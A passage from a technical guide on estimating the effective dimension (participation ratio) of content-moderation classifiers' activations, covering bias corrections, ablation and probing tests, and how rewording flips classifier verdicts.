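Centering means subtracting each coordinate's average over all texts. Software that computes singular values directly from the raw activations skips this step, which can make the estimate badly wrong. In the last layer of XLNet, a language model from 2019, *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found one coordinate with an average of 180, while the other coordinates' averages were scattered around zero. Without centering, that one average adds 180², or 32,400, to the measured variation. If everything else added 1,000 in total, PR could not exceed 1.06, even if that 1,000 were spread over hundreds of directions.

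Subtracting the mean also made a large difference in Nakamura's data. With the templates matched, 12–17 directions held 95% of the uncentered sum of squares. After he subtracted the mean, it took 76–80 directions to hold 95% of what remained. Most of the apparent concentration had come from one shift that all the prompts shared.

Centering removes large means but leaves large variances unchanged. In Chakraborty and colleagues' eight models, the highest-variance coordinate held about 9% of the total variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models. The top five together held about 19%. If 100 directions share the variance equally, PR is 100. Adding one coordinate that holds 9% of the total lowers PR to 61, and adding one that holds 17% lowers it to 28.

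Deleting the coordinate can harm the model. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links outlier coordinates in BERT and a closely related model to how often a token occurs in the pretraining data, but models still depend on these coordinates. *BERT Busters* (2021) found that disabling a small number of them significantly disrupted performance, although this changed less than 0.0001% of the model's parameters. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) found that removing whole directions can also do harm. In fine-tuned models, the dominant directions held the most essential information, so removing them made results worse.

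If the tester deleted the coordinate, PR would therefore describe a different model from the one in service. The tester can instead report PR with and without it. The tester can also winsorize the activations, replacing each coordinate's most extreme values with a cutoff such as its 99th percentile. If PR rises sharply, a few unusual texts were producing much of the variance, and they are worth reading.

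### Why small samples give a low PR

The simplest estimate, the naive PR, applies the formula to the covariance matrix of the sample. Chun and colleagues show that it is too low on average. For $n$ inputs and $q$ recorded neurons,

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{naive}}} \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{q} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}.$$

The term $1/q$ comes from neuroscience, where researchers record a few hundred neurons and want to know the dimension of a much larger population. A tester who has a classifier's weights can observe every coordinate of the layer and wants to know the dimension of that layer only. The term $1/q$ then drops out, which leaves

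$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{naive}}} \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}.$$

With a true PR of 100, this gives about 50 from 100 texts, 83 from 500 and 95 from 2,000. A rare harmful class can therefore look lower-dimensional than the allowed class only because it has fewer examples. If a collection holds 2,000 allowed texts and 100 harmful ones, and both classes have a true PR of 100, the naive values are 95 and 50, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the classifier represents harmful text in about half as many directions.

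The formula rests on several assumptions. The tester must draw the texts independently, and both the number of texts and the true PR must be large. The activations must also lie at roughly equal distances from the mean. If some lie much farther out, the sample behaves like a smaller one, and Chun and colleagues give the factor by which it shrinks:

$$\psi = \frac{\langle d^2\rangle^2}{\langle d^4\rangle},$$

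where $d$ is a text's distance from the mean and the brackets denote an average over texts. The term $1/n$ then becomes $1/(n\psi)$. Suppose one text in ten has a squared distance of 11 and the others have a squared distance of 1. Then $\psi$ is 0.31, so 500 texts count as about 154, and a true PR of 100 appears as 61 instead of 83. A mixture of long and short texts could easily produce such unevenness.

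### Averaging over distinct texts

The bias comes from comparing each text with itself. Suppose the mean activation is zero and the layer varies along 100 directions with variance 1 each. The numerator of PR is the squared total variance, 100² = 10,000. The denominator is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is 100. This sum also equals the average squared inner product, $(h_i^\top h_j)^2$, of two independently drawn activations, so a tester can estimate it from pairs of different texts without computing eigenvalues.

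The naive PR averages over all pairs, including those in which $i$ and $j$ are the same text. The inner product of an activation with itself is its squared length, about 100, and the square of that is 10,000 instead of 100. With 100 texts, there are 10,000 ordered pairs, of which 100 pair a text with itself. The average over all of them is

$$\frac{100 \times 10{,}000 + 9{,}900 \times 100}{10{,}000} = 199,$$

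so the naive PR is 10,000/199, or about 50. If we leave out the 100 self-pairs, the average returns to 100, and so does PR.

Chun and colleagues' correction applies this idea to every part of the formula. In practice, nobody knows the true mean, and an average taken from the same texts would bring self-comparisons back in. They therefore write the centering out as further products and require all the texts in each product to be different. With $K_{ij} = h_i^\top h_j$ and brackets for averages over distinct texts $i, j, l, r$, the version for a fully observed layer is

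$$\widehat{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{\langle K_{ii}K_{jj}\rangle - 2\langle K_{ii}K_{jl}\rangle + \langle K_{ij}K_{lr}\rangle}{\langle K_{ij}^2\rangle - 2\langle K_{ij}K_{jl}\rangle + \langle K_{ij}K_{lr}\rangle}.$$

The corrected estimate needs at least four texts. Chun and colleagues also rewrite the sums so that a computer does not have to go through every set of four, and the running time then grows at the same rate as for the naive PR.

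They tested the correction on Llama 3, a general language model, rather than on a content classifier. They ran 483 sentences in each of nine languages through the model and kept the last token's activation, which has 4,096 coordinates. Then they repeatedly drew smaller sets of sentences and recomputed PR. The naive value fell as the sets shrank, while the corrected value stayed nearly constant. Correcting only for the sampling of sentences worked as well as correcting for both sentences and neurons, and correcting only for neurons was no better than the naive estimate. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the naive PR was far too low in every layer, though it kept the broad shape of the curve from layer to layer. Nobody knows the true PR of Llama 3, so this test shows only that the corrected estimate is consistent between small and large samples. The evidence for accuracy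 comes from artificial data with a true dimension of 50, where the corrected estimate was close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

Corrected estimates from small samples are still imprecise. The numerator and denominator are each right on average, but their ratio has a small bias, and individual estimates still vary and can even take impossible values. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) removes sampling noise from a related measure, the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, whose true value is always at least 1. The corrected value was slightly below 1 for two of eleven language models. A tester who gets such a value should report it unchanged, because rounding up only the low values would push the average of many estimates upwards.

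A cruder remedy is to reduce the larger class to the size of the smaller one. This gives both classes a similar bias, but it shrinks real differences between them. If the true values are 100 and 50, the naive estimates from 100 texts per class are 50 and 33, so a ratio of 2 becomes 1.5. Equal sample sizes are still useful for effective rank and threshold counts, because this correction does not apply to them.

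A tester can check whether a sample is large enough by splitting it in half and comparing the leading directions of the halves. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) did this with gradients, which measure how a model's output responds to small changes in its hidden layers. For three large models, it used only 200 inputs and found that about 100 directions held 95% of the variance. But the leading 128 directions were not stable between the halves, so the paper calls its counts "sample effective ranks" and does not treat them as properties of the models.

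### Noise and split halves

Using too few texts lowers the naive PR, but noise raises it. A classifier's activations become noisy when something random accompanies the text, such as the different reasoning a guard writes on each run, or when a tester places a short phrase in several random contexts and averages the activations. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) averages over contexts in this way for single tokens. The context effects that remain after averaging add a similar amount of variance to every direction, and Oskin found that they raised PR by different amounts in different models.

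In a wide layer, even a little noise can greatly inflate the participation ratio (PR). Suppose a layer of width 768 varies along 10 directions with variance 1, so its PR is 10. Noise with variance 0.01 in every coordinate adds 7.68 to the total variance but hardly changes the sum of squared variances, so PR rises to about 30.

The remedy is to take two readings of each item with independent noise. Oskin divides the contexts into two disjoint halves and averages each half separately, which gives two vectors $h_i^{(1)}$ and $h_i^{(2)}$ for item $i$. The cross-covariance matrix is

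$$C_{12} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{(1)} - \bar h^{(1)}\right)\left(h_i^{(2)} - \bar h^{(2)}\right)^\top.$$

Variation that comes from the item appears in both readings, so it remains in $C_{12}$. The noise in the two readings is unrelated, so the products of the noise terms average to zero. With enough items, PR computed from the singular values of $C_{12}$ is 10 again in the example. Gulati and colleagues train a neural network to encode each of two views of the same data, then use the same calculation to count the variables the views share.

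With few items, comparing items with themselves still biases the estimate. For activations with a mean of zero, the tester can remove this bias by replacing $(h_i^\top h_j)^2$ in the denominator with the product of $h_i^{(1)\top} h_j^{(1)}$ and $h_i^{(2)\top} h_j^{(2)}$, again only for different items. The numerator becomes the squared average of $h_i^{(1)\top} h_i^{(2)}$, without products of an item with itself. The errors in the numerator and denominator partly cancel in the naive PR, so correcting only one may make the estimate less accurate.

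Splitting the data makes the estimate less precise. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026), which uses split halves to analyze online experiments, describes its estimate as considerably noisier because each half contains only half the customers. The paper recovers some precision by pairing the halves in both directions and averaging the results. Splitting also fails to remove noise that both halves share. Chun and colleagues explain that in their own two-reading method, anything that affects both readings alike, such as a slow drift in a recording, remains in the estimate.

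A tester might use two rewordings of each comment as the two readings. The estimate would then count only the directions along which variation survives rewording, and would discard variation that may cause failures on reworded text. In a study of robustness, this estimate can usefully supplement the ordinary PR but should not replace it.

### Pooled and within-class dimension

Even a perfect estimate of PR can answer the wrong question. Suppose each of two equally common classes varies along the same 50 directions with variance 1, and the gap between the class means adds a variance of 50 along one of them. Within each class, PR is 50. Pooling the classes gives one eigenvalue of 51 and 49 eigenvalues of 1, so

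$$\mathrm{PR}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{(51 + 49)^2}{51^2 + 49} = \frac{10{,}000}{2{,}650} \approx 3.8.$$

The gap alone accounts for the difference. Training the classifier to separate the classes further would lower pooled PR towards 1, even if the variation within each class stayed the same. A study that links low pooled PR to good accuracy may therefore show only that accurate classifiers separate their classes well.

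Pooled PR also depends on how common each class is. The gap between the class means adds a variance of $p(1-p)D^2$, where $p$ is the share of harmful texts and $D$ is the size of the gap. In the example, $D^2$ is 200. With 10% harmful texts instead of 50%, the gap adds 18 and pooled PR is about 11. With 1%, it adds 2 and pooled PR is about 47, even though the classifier and the two classes haven't changed. A test set with equal numbers of harmful and allowed texts can give a very different pooled PR from the platform's real traffic. Chun and colleagues' estimator accepts a weight for each text, so a tester can weight the test set to match the real proportions.

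Pooling can also raise PR. If one class varies along 25 directions and the other along 25 different ones, with equal variances and equal means, PR is 25 within each class and 50 for the pool. No simple rule converts within-class PR to pooled PR, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that the within-group and between-group values do not sum to the pooled value.

A tester can measure PR within classes by computing it for each class separately, or by subtracting each class's mean from its activations and pooling the results. In the example where the classes vary in different directions, each class has a PR of 25, but the pooled activations have a PR of 50. The separate values are easier to interpret. It is often useful to divide the harmful class further, because threats and spam may lie as far apart as harmful and allowed texts do.

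Within-class PR needs labels, and labeling errors bring the gap between classes back into the estimate. In the example with 50 shared directions, if 2% of the texts labeled as allowed are harmful and lie on the other side of the gap, the PR of the allowed class drops from 50 to about 40. Using the classifier's own verdicts as labels avoids human labeling, but it sorts texts by score and so cuts off part of the variation along the head's direction. Human labels are preferable where the tester has them, and texts that lie far from the rest of their class are worth rechecking.

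### Attaching an interval

The usual way to compute a confidence interval for PR is the bootstrap. The tester draws $n$ texts at random, with replacement, from the $n$ available, recomputes PR, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the tester saved several token activations per text, they must still draw whole texts, because tokens from the same text resemble one another. If a few people wrote many of the comments, it is safer to draw authors and include all the comments by each author drawn.

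The ordinary bootstrap is unreliable for PR because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct texts, and the remaining draws are repeats. Nakamura warns that this lowers the estimated rank. For the naive PR, the repeats roughly double the bias, because a text can be paired with itself either as the same draw or as a second copy. With 500 texts and a true PR of 100, the naive estimate is 83, but the resamples center on about 71, so the bootstrap interval may not contain the naive estimate.

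Chun and colleagues' weights also solve this problem. The tester weights each text by the number of times the bootstrap drew it and averages only over distinct texts, so no text is paired with a copy of itself. To compare two classifiers, the tester should use the same texts for both in each draw and compute the difference. Texts that raise or lower both values then affect the difference less.

Such an interval accounts only for the choice of texts. Training the same classifier again would also produce a different layer. Oskin trained one small language model eight times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. In the five runs that trained successfully, the PR of the early layers ranged from 98 to 107. In the three that ended with clearly worse predictions, it was between 30 and 46. If two classifiers differ in PR by less than repeated training runs do, the difference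 may have nothing to do with their design.

### What to report

A reader can interpret or repeat an estimate if the tester reports the following:

- where the texts came from, how the tester removed duplicates, and how many texts of what length remained in each class
- the exact input format, including any chat template or system prompt
- the layer, its width, and the token or pooling rule
- the formula, and whether it uses covariances or correlations
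- the naive and the corrected PR for each class, with the source of the labels
- the pooled PR, with the share of harmful texts and the distance between the class means
- the total variance within each class
- the largest share of variance that a single coordinate holds, and PR after winsorizing
- PR from half and a quarter of the texts
- the interval, what the tester resampled, and how many separately trained copies of the classifier the estimate covers

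## Checking which dimensions the decision depends on

With two labels and a linear head, the score $w^\top h + b$ changes only when the activation $h$ moves along the head's direction $w$. The head therefore reduces each text's activation to one number, whether the last layer's PR is 3 or 100.

A softmax over $c$ labels depends only on the differences between their logits, so the result depends on at most $c-1$ directions of the last layer. For a guard model that chooses between "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", the limit is two. LeanGuard's three heads depend on at most three directions in total. This limit doesn't apply to earlier layers, because the layers after them are nonlinear and can make one score depend on many directions.

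The spectrum and the head's weights together show where the variance of the score comes from. If $v_i$ is the $i$-th principal direction and $\lambda_i$ its eigenvalue, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(w^\top h) = \sum_i (w^\top v_i)^2\, \lambda_i.$$

For example, a layer could have the eigenvalues 10, 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and its head could have a weight of 0.1 on the first principal direction, 2 on the sixth and 0 on the others. The first direction would contribute 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 to the variance of the score, and the sixth would contribute 4 × 1 = 4. The sixth direction would therefore account for almost 98% of the score's variance but only 5% of the activations' variance.

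Gulati and colleagues define dimension by what a prediction needs. Their *task-relevant dimension* is the size of the smallest bottleneck that preserves the mutual information between two sets of measurements, which is how much knowing one set tells us about the other. They train networks that compress each set to $k$ numbers and look for the $k$ beyond which the mutual information stops rising. The method found the correct dimension for artificial data and for videos of pendulums. A two-label verdict depends only on the score, so we already know that one number is enough. The definition would be more informative for a target with many values, such as a list of violated categories.

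### Variance is a poor guide to influence

A trained network can give two equally important features very different amounts of variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to output two independent yes-or-no features of its input. The easy feature was a linear function of the input, and the hard one was highly nonlinear. The network classified both perfectly on new examples, and it computed both outputs linearly from its second-to-last layer. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of that layer's variance and the hard one only about 5%. In a plot of the top principal directions, the easy feature formed clear clusters and the hard one had no visible influence.

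*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which first reported the experiments, uses linear regression to predict the activations from the feature's value. The variance "explained" by the feature is the share of total variance that this prediction accounts for.

Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. Networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned first end up with more variance. Training the network on the hard feature before the easy one narrowed the gap. Features that were more common in the training data also gained variance.

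A moderation classifier could have the same imbalance. Suppose it has one head for swearing, which a word list can mostly detect, and another for veiled threats, which depend on context. The direction that encodes swearing holds 50% of the variance, the one that encodes threats holds 5%, and 90 other directions hold 0.5% each. PR is then 3.9. Deleting the threat direction lowers PR only to 3.6, but the classifier can no longer detect veiled threats.

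In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics in Low-Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran abstracts from six scientific fields through 11 language models and found that 90% of the variance often lay in less than 10% of the possible principal directions. They similarly caution that the remaining directions are not necessarily redundant. They suggest that the leading directions may encode that a passage is about physics, and weaker ones that it is about fluid dynamics. Testing this interpretation would require removing the weak directions and seeing what the model can no longer do.

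### Keeping only the top *k* directions

The simplest such test replaces each activation with its projection onto the top $k$ principal directions,

$$h^{(k)} = \bar h + \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i v_i^\top (h - \bar h),$$

passes the result through the rest of the classifier, and plots accuracy against $k$. If accuracy reaches its full value at $k = 12$, the top 12 directions are sufficient for these texts.

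The curve can overstate how many directions the decision uses. In the example with weights of 0.1 and 2, the classifier needs little more than one direction, the one ranked sixth by variance. The top five directions carry about 2% of the score's variance, so accuracy would stay poor up to $k = 5$ and jump at $k = 6$. A tester might wrongly conclude that the classifier needs all six.

Keeping the original head at each $k$ shows what the existing classifier loses, while training a new one shows whether the top $k$ directions contain enough information for some linear classifier, which is often easier to satisfy. The plot should also include the share of verdicts that match those of the full classifier, because accuracy can hide changes. If 95% of comments are allowed, a truncated classifier that allows everything is 95% accurate.

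A truncated network can match the original on familiar inputs and fail on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained two-layer language models on strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. The models had to predict each closing bracket, which requires finding the bracket it closes. Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second attention layer by projecting its keys and queries, the vectors that determine which positions exchange information, onto their leading singular directions.

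With only four directions, the simplified model reproduced nearly 100% of the full model's predictions on strings whose bracket patterns had appeared in training. On new patterns, the full model was still almost perfect, but the simplified one often gave different answers because it lacked directions that were now needed. A different simplification, in which each position attended to only one other, slightly outperformed the full model on deeper nesting. Friedman and colleagues also found a gap between simplified and full models in code completion, when they trained models on Java and tested them on other programming languages. The gap was larger for predictions that required an exact rule, such as bracket matching, than for those supported by many local clues.

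These were small models that did not classify text, but the lesson applies to moderation. A truncation curve drawn from last month's comments shows only which directions the classifier needed for those comments. To test robustness, the tester should also draw the curve for reworded or shifted text, using the principal directions from the ordinary text both times. A curve that rises more slowly on shifted text indicates that the classifier depends on weaker directions there.

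### Keeping a single coordinate

Research on *outlier dimensions*, individual coordinates with unusually high variance, takes truncation to its extreme. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) count a dimension as an outlier if its variance is at least five times the average, which in a layer of width 768 is 0.65% of the total variance. They fine-tuned eight language models on five two-label tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. None of the tasks involved toxic or harmful text.

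For each fine-tuned model, they kept only the coordinate with the highest variance, chose a threshold on it using 500 training sentences, and discarded the other coordinates. In GPT-2, average accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 79.7%, and on film reviews it hardly fell at all. The average fell from 88.2% to 71.2% in RoBERTa, an encoder closely related to BERT, and from 83.6% to 69.4% in BERT.

The task was still readable from single coordinates in those encoders, but from different ones. When Rudman and colleagues tried every coordinate in turn, the best averaged 82.2% in BERT and 87.7% in RoBERTa. These coordinates usually had high variance too, ranking on average at the 97th percentile in BERT and the 94th in RoBERTa. Choosing the best of several hundred favors coordinates that score well by chance, which may explain some of the seven cases in which one coordinate beat the whole model.

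This seems to conflict with the finding that variance is a poor guide to influence, but the number of tasks may explain the difference. In a network fine-tuned for a single two-label task, the gap between the classes adds variance to every coordinate along which they differ, so coordinates with high variance also tend to be useful. In Lampinen and colleagues' network, two tasks competed for the same layer. A classifier with several heads or many policy categories is closer to their case.

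Rudman and colleagues conclude that the value of a single coordinate "drives downstream model decisions", but their test shows only that the coordinate is sufficient for the task. The head may not rely on it. If the difference between classes is spread across 300 coordinates, each may classify well alone even though the head gives each a small weight. The result does suggest one reason why deleting a high-variance coordinate can do harm, which is that in some classifiers the decision can be read from that coordinate alone.

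*Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023) uses "outlier dimension" in a different sense, to mean a single weight that changes unusually much during fine-tuning, so its counts describe parameters rather than activations.

### Removing directions one at a time

To find out whether a classifier relies on a direction, a tester can remove that direction from the activation, leave the others unchanged, and count how many verdicts change. For a principal direction $v_i$, the modified activation is $h - v_i v_i^\top (h - \bar h)$, which sets the text's position along $v_i$ to the average. If that average is large, setting the position to zero instead can move the activation far from any the classifier has processed before.

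With a linear head on the last layer, removing $v_i$ changes the score by exactly $-(w^\top v_i)\, v_i^\top(h - \bar h)$, so no experiment is needed. The test is more useful in earlier layers, where the effect on the score is hard to calculate. Part of the change in score may occur because the removal gives later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on. Removing a few random directions with similar variance gives a baseline for this effect.

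Removing directions one at a time can miss redundant ones. Suppose two coordinates each add 2 to the score of a harmful text and nothing to the score of an allowed one, and the threshold is 1. Harmful texts score 4 with both coordinates and 2 with either one removed. Removing one therefore changes no verdict, and a tester would conclude that neither matters. Removing both lowers the score to 0, and the classifier allows every harmful text. Removing pairs or groups helps, but a layer of width 768 has 294,528 pairs.

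A large effect is easier to interpret because it means the existing classifier depends on that direction for those texts. But if the direction mixes several features, such as threats and swearing, the tester cannot tell from a drop in accuracy which one the classifier was using.

### Retraining a probe after removal

A tester can also remove a direction and train a new linear probe on what remains. *Null It Out* (2020) repeats this step in a procedure called iterative nullspace projection. The procedure trains a linear classifier to predict some property, projects the activations onto the space perpendicular to the classifier's weights, and repeats both steps until no linear classifier does better than guessing. One round is usually not enough because several directions can each capture part of the property.

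The number of rounds can exceed the dimension of the property because it depends on which directions are removed. Suppose a layer has two coordinates. Harmful and allowed texts are equally common, and within each class the coordinates are normally distributed and uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1. The class means differ by 2 on the first coordinate and by 1 on the second. The best linear probe gives the noisier coordinate less weight, so it uses the direction (1, 2), and its accuracy is 76%. After we remove that direction, the class means still differ along the perpendicular direction, and a second probe reaches 64%, so the procedure takes two rounds. If we had removed the direction (2, 1), which joins the two means, no linear probe would have done better than chance after one round.

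*LEACE* (2023) proves in general that no linear probe can beat a constant guess under any convex loss if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. The "if" half follows from two facts. The average of a linear score over a class equals the score at the class mean, and the average of a convex loss is never lower than the loss at the average score. When the means coincide, a constant guess therefore does at least as well as any linear probe. The LEACE method equalizes the means while changing the activations as little as possible. For a two-label property, it removes at most one direction, after rescaling the layer so that all directions have equal variance. Any two-label property would have a dimension of one by this count, even if the older procedure needs thirty rounds.

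*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) gives an example in which iterative nullspace projection does not find the best directions to remove, and *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that the method can fail. The number of projection rounds therefore depends on the method as well as the layer.

A probe that fails after removal doesn't prove that the information is gone, either. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that the guarantee covers only linear probes and only the data used to compute the removal. They also found that after they erased one facial attribute from the activations of four image models, a linear probe could often still detect it among faces that shared a second attribute. In moderation, a tester might erase information about swearing from the activations for all comments, find that a probe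 over all comments fails, and overlook that a probe can still detect swearing among the toxic ones.

Conversely, we can't infer anything about the original head from a new probe's success. If we remove its direction, the head's score becomes the same for every text, but a new probe may still reach 90% from directions that the deployed classifier never used.

A linear probe can succeed just because the layer is wide. In a layer of width 4,096, it can perfectly separate almost any 4,000 texts into any two groups, even groups assigned at random. For this reason, Saglam and colleagues excluded from their tests two fields that each had fewer than 4,000 abstracts. Testers should therefore measure a retrained probe's accuracy on texts it was not trained on, and that accuracy should drop to chance when they shuffle the training labels.

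### Probing one model for 55 kinds of harm

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) combined several of these tests to study how a language model represents harm. They mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general chat model rather than a guard model. For each of 55 harmful topics, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons, they trained a linear probe in every layer to distinguish ten prompts on that topic from ten harmless prompts. The probes used the output of the attention step at each token and were about 90% accurate on held-out data.

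Each probe has a weight vector $w_k$ with 4,096 coordinates. Shah and colleagues put the 55 vectors in a matrix and computed its singular values. They defined the "effective rank" $K$ as the smallest number of components that hold at least a share $\tau$ of the *energy*, the sum of the squared singular values. This is a threshold count like $k_\tau$, not the entropy-based measure. With $\tau = 0.95$, $K$ was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last, so in those layers one component held at least 95% of the energy of all 55 probes.

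This is the rank of a set of probe vectors, not of the activations. It shows that the probes point in nearly the same direction. The activations could vary along hundreds of other directions without changing $K$, so their PR could be 5 or 500.

The probes can still differ when $K = 1$. Suppose each probe is the sum of a shared vector of length 1 and its own private vector of length 0.22, with all these vectors perpendicular to one another. The first component then carries 95.5% of the energy, and $K$ is 1. If we subtract the average probe first, the remaining energy is spread evenly over 54 directions, and $K$ rises to 52. The private vectors might distinguish a scam from a threat.

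The shared part may also reflect the comparison set. All the probes used harmless prompts from the same collection of everyday instructions, so each could have learned partly how those prompts differ from any other text. Some of the words with the highest harm scores, including "say", "top", "Halifax" and "the", support this. The probes also gave a high score to "weapon" in a sentence about a chef's kitchen tools. When Shah and colleagues combined the probes and tested them on other harmful prompts and on school mathematics problems, accuracy averaged 65% across the layers.

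However, pushing Llama's activations against the shared direction during generation cut the success rate of an automated attack from 94% to 50%. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the attack succeeded every time with or without the push, and the probes were less concentrated on one component.

Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe for the same topic. The new probes were still about 87% accurate, which they take as a sign that each topic may have a nonlinear representation. A simpler possibility, as in the two-coordinate example, is that removing a trained probe's direction usually leaves some difference between the class means, so a second linear probe can succeed even if the classes differ only in their means. With so few prompts per topic, tokens from the same prompt may also have appeared in both the training and test data, which would inflate the accuracy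 of both sets of probes.

### When a rewording flips the verdict

None of these tests measures how often a rewording will change a verdict, but for a linear head we can calculate it. Let $u$ be the head's direction scaled to length 1, and let $m$ be the margin, the distance along $u$ from the activation to the threshold. A rewording displaces the activation by some vector $\Delta$. The verdict flips if $\Delta$ moves the activation along $u$ towards the threshold by more than $m$.

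Suppose the displacements along $u$ follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The flip probability is then

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{s}\right), \qquad s^2 = u^\top D\, u,$$

where $D$ is the covariance matrix of the displacements and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

The same total displacement can be harmless or damaging, depending on its direction. Let the total variance of the displacements be 16 and the margin be 2. If the variance is spread evenly over four directions, one of which is the head's, each has a variance of 4, so $s$ is 2 and the flip probability is $\Phi(-1)$, or 15.9%. The table extends the example and adds the chance that at least one of ten independent rewordings flips the verdict.

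| Where the displacement variance of 16 lies | $s$ | One rewording | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| All along the head's direction | 4 | 30.9% | 98% |
| Evenly over 4 directions, including the head's | 2 | 15.9% | 82% |
| Evenly over 16 directions, including the head's | 1 | 2.3% | 21% |
| Only at right angles to the head's direction | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Spreading the displacements over more directions lowers the flip rate here, but only because the head's direction is always among them. If the head's direction were random in a layer of width 768, the average $s^2$ would be 16/768, or about 0.02, whether the displacements were spread over 4 directions or 400. With fewer directions, the head is less likely to overlap with them, but any overlap raises $s^2$ more, and the two effects cancel on average.

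The formula also shows why the average margin is misleading. Suppose $s$ is 2, and 90% of texts have a margin of 6 while 10% have a margin of 1. The flip probabilities are 0.1% and 30.9%, which average 3.2% across all texts, and almost all flips come from the texts near the threshold. Using the average margin of 5.5 would give 0.3%, about a tenth of the true rate.

Rewordings may also push scores in one direction. If a chatbot writes them, they may all be slightly more polite than the originals, which would lower the scores of harmful texts. If the average push towards the threshold is $a$, the probability becomes $\Phi(-(m-a)/s)$. With $m = 2$, $s = 1$ and $a = 1$, it rises from 2.3% to 15.9%. Real displacements may also be extreme more often than a normal distribution predicts, so measured flip rates can exceed the formula's.

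A tester can estimate $s$ from scores alone by taking the standard deviation of the score change between originals and rewordings. Measuring in logits doesn't change the ratio of $m$ to $s$, because it multiplies both by the same factor. Unlike PR, the ratio also stays the same if a developer stretches the activations along one direction and reduces the head's weight on it to match.

In earlier layers, the calculation holds only approximately and for small displacements. The gradient of the score, which points in the direction of its fastest increase, replaces $w$. The gradient can differ from text to text, so the decision can be sensitive to many directions across a collection.

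### What would let PR predict flips

The PR of ordinary activations appears nowhere in the formula. The dimension that matters is that of the displacements, and even that matters only through the variance along the head's direction. For PR to predict flips across a group of classifiers anyway, four things would have to be roughly true:

- Rewordings displace activations along the directions in which ordinary texts already differ, and in the same proportions.
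- The displacement variance along the head's direction is close to the average of the eigenvalues of $D$, weighted by their shares of the variance.
- The total displacement variance $T$ is similar in all the classifiers.
- The margins are similar too.

The weighted average in the second condition equals $T/\mathrm{PR}$, so the flip probability becomes $\Phi(-m\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}/T})$, and a higher PR means fewer flips.

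The second condition alone can fail badly. If the displacements have variances 10, 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, their PR is 3.03, and with a margin of 2 the formula predicts a flip probability of 22%. The true probability is 26% if the head lies along the first direction and 2.3% if it lies along the sixth.

Margins are also a problem because they depend on the same activations. Suppose spreading the variance over more directions halves the standard deviation of ordinary scores. If displacements have the same shape as ordinary variation, $s$ halves too. But if the threshold lies near the middle of the scores, typical margins also halve, so $m/s$ stays the same and PR has no effect.

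A classifier with a higher pooled PR can even be less robust. In the earlier example, two equally common classes share 50 directions of variance 1. We now add a threshold midway between their means and rewordings with $s = 1$ along the line joining the means. If the means are 14.1 apart, pooled PR is 3.8, as before, and a text at its class mean has a margin of 7.1 and practically never flips. If the means are 2.8 apart, pooled PR is 47, the margin is 1.4, and the text flips 7.9% of the time. Within-class PR is 50 in both cases, so it does not distinguish them.

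PR could still correlate with flips indirectly, for instance if a training method raises PR and also makes the head less sensitive to wording. The formula cannot rule this out. Checking the conditions on the displacements requires rewordings, and a tester who has those can count the flips directly. The case for PR as an early warning therefore depends on whether it has predicted failures in classifiers that were also tested on shifted text.

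## Measuring failures on reworded and shifted text

To find out whether effective dimension predicts robustness, a tester needs a measure of robustness at least as reliable as the estimate of dimension. Computing a flip rate only requires scoring some texts and their rewordings, but the same verdicts can produce a rate of 2% or 45%, depending on how the tester groups and counts them.

### Making rewordings that keep their label

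The tester starts with texts labeled harmful and texts labeled allowed, and produces the same number of variants of each text, for example ten. Someone who has not seen the classifier's predictions then checks whether each variant keeps the original's meaning and has the same label under the policy.

These checks can give different results. In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite online comments. It changed "Are you really that ignorant?" to "Are you truly that uninformed?", which asks the same thing more politely. If the policy forbids rudeness, a classifier may be right to flag only the first version. It also changed "a NASTY WOMAN" to "one fierce woman", which is closer to a compliment. They checked rewrites of harmful comments by hand and found that 19 of 200 from one source and 16 of 100 from another had become harmless.

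Checking paraphrases by hand is slow, so Pinneri and Louizos used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to write them and to reject those that changed the meaning. They tested this filter on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity on a scale from 0 to 5. If pairs rated 4 or higher count as equivalent, 64% of the pairs the filter accepted were equivalent, and it found 57% of all equivalent pairs. When the filter accepted only pairs that the model judged equivalent with a probability of at least 0.98, 92% of accepted pairs were equivalent, but it found only 6.5% of all equivalent pairs.

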